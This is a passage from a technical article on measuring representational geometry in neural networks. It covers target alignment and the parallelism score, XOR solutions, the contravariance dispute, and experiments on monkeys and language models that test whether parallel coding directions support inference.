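Their analysis treats the kernel as a sum over units. If v is the list of one unit's activities over all inputs, that unit contributes the table vvᵀ. They call each such list a feature. They collected the known function-preserving changes for networks with one hidden layer and proved that all of them act on the features in just three ways, or the reverse of these:

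- **Addition** brings in new features, from units with zero outgoing weight or from groups of units whose effects on the output cancel.
- **Duplication** repeats a feature and divides its outgoing weight among the copies.
- **Scaling** multiplies a feature by a number and divides its outgoing weight by the same number. ReLU allows any positive number. Tanh allows only −1, which leaves the kernel unchanged.

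For ReLU, the kernel then splits into an essential part, from features that the function requires, and an auxiliary part, from features that it doesn't. Every network related by these changes keeps each essential feature in some form, but that feature's weight in the kernel can be arbitrarily small. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that the list of function-preserving changes is complete.

### Six solutions to XOR

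Theiss and colleagues also trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on the XOR of two inputs, each +1 or −1. The 296 that reached a negligible loss fell into six types. Each type has a simple formula, and all six formulas give exactly the same outputs on the four inputs, 0.707 for one class and −0.707 for the other.

In two of the types, the two hidden units respond in opposite directions from a shared boundary. One of these types has

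h = (ReLU(u), ReLU(−u)), with output |u| − 0.707,

where u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. One class has u = √2 or −√2, and the other has u = 0 for both of its inputs. Divided by √2, the four representations are (1,0) and (0,1) for the first class and (0,0) twice for the second. The steps between the classes are (1,0) and (0,1), so the PS of the label is 0. The covariance form gives a target alignment of 0.45.

In the other four types, both units respond in the same direction but start at different points. One of them has

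h = (ReLU(u), ReLU(u + √2)), with output 2·ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 0.707.

The first class is now at (1,2) and (0,0), and the second class is at (0,1) twice. The steps are (1,1) and (0,−1), and the cosine between them is −0.71. Target alignment is 0.10.

| Solution type | Target alignment | PS of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions (2 types) | 0.45 | 0 |
| Same direction (4 types) | 0.10 | −0.71 |

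The two networks with formulas above give the same output everywhere in the square whose corners are the four tested inputs, and differ only beyond one corner. Two networks can therefore have different scores even when they behave the same way over the whole range of interest.

Two networks can also have the same scores but compute different functions. The second of the opposite-direction types has the output 0.707 − |w|, with w = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. It has the same two scores as the first type and the same outputs on the four inputs, but at the centre of the square, where x₁ = x₂ = 0, it outputs 0.707 while the first outputs −0.707.

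### How far the scores can move

Theiss and colleagues compared a network's kernel with a fixed reference kernel, such as one from brain recordings, and asked how much their similarity can vary among networks that compute the same function. For ReLU and similar activation functions, they proved that the range of similarity grows with every added unit until it reaches a maximum. The ends of this maximal range depend on the activation function, the tested inputs and the reference kernel, but not on the function the network computes.

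Similarities arbitrarily close to −1 and 1 are possible if the tested inputs are linearly independent after appending a constant 1 to each. This usually holds when there are fewer inputs than pixels. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are enough, which is 5 for four inputs and 4,949 for a hundred.

These numbers don't apply directly to target alignment. Theiss and colleagues correlate only the off-diagonal entries of the kernels, without centring the representations first, whereas target alignment includes the diagonal and uses centred kernels. For the opposite-direction XOR types, all off-diagonal entries are zero, so their measure is undefined, but target alignment is 0.45. Target alignment also can't be negative, so it has no counterpart to a similarity of −1.

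The mechanism carries over because a centred kernel is still a sum over units. For target alignment with a single label, one added unit is enough. Under the same condition on the inputs, a ReLU unit with zero outgoing weight can output g for every square and 0 for every circle. As g grows, target alignment and the PS of shape both approach 1. If the unit instead responds to colour or to the XOR, target alignment approaches 0, while the PS of shape stays the same for colour and approaches −1 for the XOR.

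The scores have a narrower range when the inputs don't meet the condition. The XOR inputs form a flat square, and for such inputs no ReLU unit can raise a layer's target alignment above 0.577 or its PS above 0, the limits derived earlier. Adding units to the XOR networks can therefore change their scores but can't make their hidden layers mirror the structure of the labels.

### When the geometry is unique

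Minimising a norm can restore a unique kernel in nonlinear networks too. Theiss and colleagues took all ReLU networks related by their function-preserving changes and selected those with the smallest sum of squared weights, including hidden-unit biases. The auxiliary part of the kernel then vanishes if the network is wide enough and the function doesn't need extra units that produce a purely linear term. The weight of each essential feature in the kernel also matches its contribution to the output.

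The kernel may still not be unique, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have the same kink and a network can sometimes divide a contribution between them in several ways. If the required features are linearly independent in a certain sense, only one division works and the kernel is unique, no matter how many units we add. All six XOR solutions meet this condition.

This result carries over to both scores in full, because the kernel determines target alignment and the PS.

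Uniqueness holds only among networks that compute the same function for every possible input. For the same-direction XOR types, selecting the smallest weights raises target alignment from 0.10 to 0.21 and the PS from −0.71 to −0.47. For the opposite-direction types, target alignment stays at 0.45 and the PS stays at 0. The scores therefore still differ between networks with the same outputs on all four inputs, even when each network has the smallest weights its function allows.

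Minimising the representation norm gives similar results, but a minimum may not exist. If a unit is inactive on every tested input, its incoming weights can grow without limit while its outgoing weight shrinks towards zero, so the objective keeps falling without ever reaching its lower limit.

### Does training find such solutions?

The constructions above are possible, but training might never produce them. Nothing in gradient descent pushes a network to form a large colour unit that the readout doesn't use, and several common practices tend to keep norms small. A penalty on all weights shrinks any unused unit. Small starting weights also tend to give hidden layers organised by the task, as in the MNIST networks before Braun and colleagues altered them.

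The XOR networks give some support to this view. When each unit is rescaled to minimize its squared weights, the squared weights add up to 4 for the opposite-direction types and 7.5 for the same-direction types, leaving out the output bias. Training produced the two opposite-direction types 88 and 83 times, and each of the four same-direction types between 25 and 34 times. This fits a preference for small weights, but the opposite-direction types could also be easier to reach from random starting weights for some other reason. The preference was not strong, since 125 of the 296 networks ended up as one of the same-direction types.

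Without a weight penalty, gradient descent does not change an unused unit once the training error is zero. Trained networks can also differ in their scores without deliberate manipulation, as Alleman and colleagues' tanh and ReLU networks did on the same task.

### The contravariance dispute

A stronger argument for convergence is based on task difficulty. Under the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them must resemble each other. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this principle into theorems.

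One measure of a task's difficulty for a given layer is the smallest number of units that the layer must use for the network to solve the task. A ReLU unit counts as used if the inputs fall on both sides of its kink and its outgoing weights are not all zero. Suppose an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's preactivations at this layer into another network's, and a second affine map does the same at the next layer. Then every used unit in the first network is a rescaled copy of a unit in the second, because each used unit bends the function computed by the next layer, and an affine map can't remove or move a bend. If a task requires at least 60 units in a layer of 100, at least 60 per cent of that layer's units must therefore match units in the other network.

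A further theorem assumes a match only between the final layers. If two networks are minimal, meaning that they have no redundant units, and their final layers match up to an affine map, then the units in their earlier layers match as well. The exceptions occupy a set of weights with zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that minimal solutions to hard tasks probably inevitably converge.

They name two assumptions that still need testing: that real networks are close to minimal, and that training doesn't steer weights towards the exceptions. On minimality, they argue that layer widths are modest compared with the breadth of tasks such as predicting text, and that larger models keep improving, which suggests that networks use their extra units. This evidence is indirect. They suggest measuring how many units a task requires by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

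In reply to the 2024 form of the principle, Theiss and colleagues argue that a harder task leaves fewer solutions only if the size of the network stays fixed. In practice, models grow along with their tasks, so the number of possible implementations need not shrink. They conclude that difficulty alone can't explain why networks converge, and that some constraint on the implementation, such as a small norm, must also contribute.

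The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi don't contradict this, since minimality is such a constraint. How close trained networks are to minimal remains in dispute, and neither paper measures it.

Two networks can have matching units and still get different raw scores. Yamins and Nayebi prove this for centred kernels with two networks that compute the same function from the same two features. One has M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other has the reverse. The centred kernel alignment between the two networks is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for M = 10 and approaches 0 as M grows.

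If the two features are shape and colour, and both networks output both labels, the networks' target alignments for shape alone are 0.995 and 0.10, but both score 0.77 for the two labels together. The parallelism score of shape is 1 in both networks, because copying shape and colour units adds no XOR component.

Yamins and Nayebi propose two ways to remove such differences before comparing kernels. One counts each distinct feature once and scales it to length one. With this correction, both networks have a target alignment of 1 for the two labels. But, like standardising units, it can overstate features that have little effect on the output. The other correction weights each feature by the size of its activity times the size of its outgoing weights. This weighting minimises the representation norm. In the layer (1,3,3), it gives the colour and XOR units zero weight and restores the two-point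 layer.

### Which inferences survive

Some conclusions about function do follow from geometry. If two inputs have the same representation, and the output depends on the input only through this layer, the outputs must be equal. A network with exactly the two-point layer can't respond differently to red and blue squares, whatever its readout. If some connections bypass the layer, as in transformers, the argument holds only when the representation includes the activity they carry.

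A weaker version holds for layers close to the two-point layer. The outputs for two inputs can differ by at most the length of the readout's weight vector times the distance between their representations. In the layer (1,0.3,0), which has a target alignment of 0.996, the red and blue squares are 0.6 apart, so their outputs can differ by at most 0.6 if the weight vector has length 1, but by up to 6 if it has length 10. A high score limits the influence of colour only in combination with the length of the weight vector and the scale of the activities, so both need to be reported with the score.

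Low scores support even weaker conclusions about the learned function. A network can give every label correctly even when its target alignment is arbitrarily close to zero or its PS is negative.

Comparisons between networks trained in the same way are more reliable, but they are evidence about training, not about the learned function. If several such networks score higher than their untrained copies, training has reorganised the layer around the labels. For networks trained with a penalty, researchers can compare the measured score with the one predicted from the minimum-norm kernel. A gap could mean that training stopped early, that the layer has unused features, or that the penalty favours a different norm.

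Showing that the network uses part of a layer's activity requires looking at the outgoing weights. In the last hidden layer, if the readout has weights v₁, v₂ and v₃ along e1, e2 and e3, the output is a·v₁·s + b·v₂·c + d·v₃·s·c. In the layer (1,3,3) with weights 1, 0 and 0, only the shape part reaches the output, although it accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance. Reporting these contributions alongside the raw score, or recomputing the score after weighting each unit by its outgoing weights, distinguishes what the layer represents from what the readout uses. In earlier layers, the outgoing weights show only what enters the next layer, and later layers can amplify or cancel it. Showing use there requires changing the activity and measuring the effect on the output.

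## Testing whether the geometry matters for behaviour

A network can have a high target alignment or PS without using that geometry to produce its output. To connect a score to behaviour, researchers can compare the geometry when a system succeeds with the geometry when it fails. They can also change the geometry and see whether behaviour changes too.

### Error trials in monkeys

In the monkey experiment, Bernardi and colleagues compared correct trials with error trials. They looked at the 900 milliseconds ending just after an image appeared, when information about the context could help the monkey choose its response. On error trials, CCGP for context was 0.11 lower in the hippocampus and 0.07 lower in each of the two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly.

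This could mean that errors happen when context loses its generalisable format, even though the neurons still carry the information. But average decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07 depending on the area. The uncertainty in decoding accuracy was about three times as large as for CCGP, so the recordings don't establish that decoding was unaffected. The test also used CCGP rather than the PS, and CCGP can fall because activity becomes noisier, even if the coding directions stay parallel.

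*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024) reports a similar link in neurosurgical patients. Their hippocampal neurons represented context in a generalisable format only after the patients had learned to infer it.

### A reversal task for language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang turned this kind of task into text. Each line describes one trial and contains one of four made-up words (such as "baf"), the response "left" or "right", and a reward of $25 or $5. A hidden context determines the correct response to each word. Every 15 to 32 trials, the context switches without warning, which reverses the correct response to all four words.

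After a switch, a model that has learned this structure can work out the new responses to the other three words from the first trial, while one that has learned four separate associations has to be shown each word again.

The researchers tested 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for 30 sessions each. They recorded the model's choice as "left" or "right", depending on which it assigned a higher probability of coming next. Then they added the correct response and its reward to the text, whatever the model had chosen.

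They discarded sessions in which the model hadn't learned the responses by the end of the blocks. A remaining session counted as showing inference if the model was right significantly more often than chance on the first new word after the trial that revealed each switch. In a session with 12 switches, this required at least 10 correct answers. Only 16 per cent of sessions showed inference.

To measure the geometry, Zeng and Wang recorded hidden states at two moments, just before the word appeared and just after it, when the model was about to respond. They left out the embedding layer and the final layer, joined the activity of the other layers into one vector, and scaled it to length one. They also analysed the lower, middle and higher layers separately.

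Context, response and reward size define eight conditions, which allow 35 balanced dichotomies. For each dichotomy, the researchers computed decoding accuracy, CCGP and the maximum PS over all 24 pairings, using correct trials only. In a second analysis, they took two words at a time and measured whether context had the same direction for both.

| Variable and moment | PS without inference | PS with inference |
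|---|---|---|
| Context, before the word | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Context, after the word | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Context across pairs of words, after the word | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Word identity across contexts, after the word | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The models represented the words in nearly the same way in both contexts, whether or not they showed inference. The PS of context was higher in sessions with inference, most consistently in the higher layers. The response was easier to decode in these sessions, but its PS was lower.

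### What the difference between sessions means

The PS of context probably rises from 0.60 to 0.70 before the word appears because the context step gets longer relative to the noise, not because its direction changes. The next word is random, so the model's activity before it appears can't depend on which of the four conditions within a context will follow. The four condition means should therefore be the same apart from noise, and the true PS of context should be close to 1. The measured scores are lower because each mean comes from only 15 trials. By the earlier formula for noisy condition means, making the context step about a quarter longer relative to the noise would raise the PS from 0.60 to 0.70.

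After the word appears, the four conditions do differ, so the increase from 0.41 to 0.50 is better evidence that the direction became more consistent. At 0.50, two context steps are still 60 degrees apart on average.

Model size may also explain some of the difference. Larger models showed inference in a greater share of sessions (a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of model size), and they also had a higher PS for context before the word. Zeng and Wang pooled the sessions of all 11 models, and their permutation test shuffled sessions without regard to the model. Comparing sessions within each model would remove the influence of size.

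They also found that, within sessions that showed inference, the PS of context was lower on error trials. This extends the monkey result from CCGP to the PS, but the lower score has a simple alternative explanation. Many errors come right after a switch, when the evidence available to the model still supports the old context. The analysis labels each trial with the true context, so a model that consistently represents the wrong context would also get a lower score.

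### Related measures on other large models

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They trained linear probes on 10 per cent of the combinations of properties such as shape, size and colour, then tested them on unseen combinations. Accuracy was higher for models whose representations were closer to a sum of one part per property, which corresponds to d = 0 in the running example. The same trend appeared when models classified images by comparing them with text prompts, which is how people normally use CLIP.

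The directions for one property had an average similarity of about 0.54, so they were only partly parallel. The evidence is also correlational, and the models differ in many other ways.

Uselis and colleagues prove that a strict form of generalisation requires a perfect sum of parts, with perpendicular directions for different properties. In this form, probes must classify every combination correctly and assign it exactly the same probabilities, whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. High accuracy requires much less. The warped square (1,1,0.5), for example, had a nearly perfect CCGP.

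Results on analogies give less support to the idea that good behaviour depends on parallel steps inside the model. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) tested how well parallel steps predict people's ratings of analogies. The regression coefficient was 0.193 in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and between 0.033 and 0.094 in the layers of four large language models. The models can evidently produce analogies that people like without correspondingly parallel steps in their layers.

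The link between geometry and behaviour can also depend on the task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) measured how the straightness of the path through Gemma 2's hidden states changed as the text went on. The path became straighter in natural text and in tasks with a grid structure, but this pattern did not hold when the model had to learn from a few examples or answer questions.

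### Training that changes both geometry and behaviour

Zeng and Wang next fine-tuned the models (continued training them) on text from the reversal task. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They trained the models to predict the response and reward on all trials except those that revealed a switch. The words in the later tests were new to the models.

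The share of sessions with inference rose from 16 to 76 per cent, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.77. The PS of context increased from 0.48 to 0.64 and its CCGP from 0.59 to 0.67. Learning the task was enough to increase the PS, since nobody had trained the models to have parallel coding directions. The experiment doesn't show that the higher PS caused the better performance, because training could have produced both.

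Ito and colleagues had found the same pattern in small ReLU networks. They trained the networks on simpler tasks, then tested them on all 64 combinations of rules without further training. As the networks learned the simpler tasks, their PS and their accuracy on the full task rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues concluded that the abstract representations directly helped the networks generalise, but any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

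Comparing different kinds of preparation also weakens their conclusion. Networks prepared on two-rule tasks reached 71 per cent accuracy, and networks prepared on both one-rule and two-rule tasks reached 92 per cent. The PS did not increase significantly between the two groups, so something else must explain much of the improvement.

### Training directly for parallelism

To test the opposite direction, Zeng and Wang trained the original models to have parallel coding directions, with no reward for predicting text. The procedure has four steps:

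1. Average the hidden states of all trials in a batch that share the same context, response and reward. This gives eight condition means.
2. For each of these three variables, compute the four coding directions, holding the other two variables fixed.
3. Penalise each pair of coding directions for the same variable according to how far its cosine falls below 1.
4. Add up the penalties for the three variables and adjust the added weights to reduce the total.

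The share of sessions with inference rose from 16 to 43 per cent, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The gain depended on which layers the penalty applied to.

| Layers with the penalty | Gain in accuracy | PS of context after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.05, not significant | 0.28 in the lower layers, up from 0.14 |
| Middle | 0.17 | 0.67 to 0.78 in the middle and higher layers |
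| Higher | 0.21 | About 0.87 in the higher layers |
| All | 0.18 | Increased mainly in the middle and higher layers |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because each trained model is compared with its original version, so differences in model size cannot explain the result. It also goes further than the experiments by Yang and colleagues on DINOv3 and Gemma 4, because the penalty on the geometry changed the models' own answers. Those experiments raised the PS but tested only an added classifier.

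A higher PS did not always come with higher accuracy. Models with the penalty on their higher layers had a PS of about 0.87 in those layers, but were right on about 66 per cent of first inference trials. The models fine-tuned on the task had a PS of 0.64 across all layers and were right on 77 per cent. The two PS values come from different sets of layers, but nothing in them suggests that the PS alone determines accuracy.

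### Other reasons why the penalty could help

The penalty in Zeng and Wang's method sorts hidden states by the true context, the correct response and the reward, although they describe the method as working without additional annotations. The models normally have to infer the context from the text, and the correct response is the answer they are supposed to give.

The structure of the task makes this a serious problem. Suppose "baf" and "teq" require "left" in one context and "right" in the other, while the other two words require the opposite. The XOR of context and response then identifies which pair a word belongs to. If context replaces shape in the running example and response replaces colour, the word pair is the XOR part d.

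The models represent the words strongly, so d is probably large before training. To make the coding directions of context and response parallel, training has to make both parts strong compared with d. A strong response part means the model has worked out the correct response. The penalty could therefore help because it rewards finding the answer, rather than because parallel directions are useful in themselves. This would also explain the small gain in the lower layers, where the models represent the words clearly but the context only weakly.

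Training also changes more than the geometry, since the added weights can alter what the model attends to and how strongly it favours each answer. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes this problem in a related experiment that mixed the hidden states of different inputs during training. The researchers held the overall size of the weights fixed but couldn't rule out that the mixing affected learning in other ways, such as through the gradients.

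The PS also stops being an independent measure once training optimises it. A high score in the penalised layers mainly shows that the optimisation worked. As the function-preserving changes showed, copying a unit can raise the PS without changing the output. The models' answers and the PS in layers without the penalty are better evidence.

### Controls for the causal claim

Zeng and Wang used null models to test whether their measured scores exceeded chance, but their Methods describe no control for the training itself. An obvious control would be to apply the same penalty after shuffling the trials' condition labels. This would show whether the improvement comes from this kind of training in general.

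Two experiments with other kinds of intervention show why such a control matters. In *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM* (2026), a small model controlling a simulated robot succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts without information about the geometry of the scene and in 12 of 20 with it. A control model that received this information at the wrong times during training succeeded in 15 of 20. This experiment concerned the geometry of the scene, not of a hidden layer, but without the control, the improvement from 7 to 12 would have looked like a benefit of accurate information.

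In the other experiment, *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) did change the hidden states of a reasoning model, by adding vectors that represent particular actions. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors among the actions reduced accuracy. In the late layers, the swapped vectors helped about as much as the correct ones, though the effect varied and the test covered only some of the layers.

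A shuffled constraint would still not isolate parallelism, because shuffling also removes the information about the true context and response. A control that isolates it would keep the true labels and remove only the reward for parallel directions. One could train the same added weights to make each variable decodable, with a separate classifier for every setting of the other two variables, until decoding accuracy matched that of the models trained for parallelism. If this also raised the PS, an extra penalty could keep it down. If inference then improved as much as it did in the models trained for parallelism, the labels would explain the improvement. A smaller gain would be evidence that parallel directions help.

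One can also edit the hidden states while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. For example, one can add either a colour signal or an equally strong XOR signal to the two-point layer (1,0,0), along the same new direction. Both edits lower target alignment equally, but only the XOR signal lowers the PS. A fixed linear readout of shape would make the same number of errors after either edit. If the XOR signal caused more errors, then later layers must depend on shape having the same direction in both colours. Such dependence is plausible in the reversal task because the model has to apply what it learned from one word to the others.

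Researchers can also check a test by running it on a network where the answer is known. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) does this for a procedure that distinguishes signals a model uses from signals that are present but unused. The researchers built cases in which a signal was used, equally easy to recover but unused, or replaced by matched content with no signal. The procedure classified all three correctly in each of three runs. A similar check for parallelism could add units with parallel coding directions and outgoing weights of zero. A sound test should show that the network doesn't use them.

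### What target alignment would add

Zeng and Wang did not compute target alignment, which could have shown how the penalty raised the PS. Suppose a layer starts as a tetrahedron, with context, response and word pair equally strong (1,1,1). Training can raise the PS of context to 0.8 either by making context three times as strong or by making the word pair a third as strong.

| Layer (context, response, word pair) | PS of context | Target alignment with context |
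|---|---|---|
| Before training (1,1,1) | 0 | 0.577 |
| Stronger context (3,1,1) | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Weaker word pair (1,1,⅓) | 0.8 | 0.70 |

Context is also easier to decode in the layer (3,1,1), so an improvement in behaviour could come from the stronger context signal. That couldn't explain an improvement in the layer (1,1,⅓), where the strength of context hasn't changed.

The models fine-tuned on the task probably had a stronger context signal, because decoding accuracy for context rose from 0.75 to 0.87 along with the PS. For the models trained for parallelism, Zeng and Wang report CCGP and the PS but not decoding accuracy. Computing target alignment with context for each group of layers before and after training would help separate the two explanations. With eight conditions, an unstructured layer would score 0.378. A layer made up only of equally strong parts for context, response and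 reward would score 0.577 for context and 1 for the three labels together.
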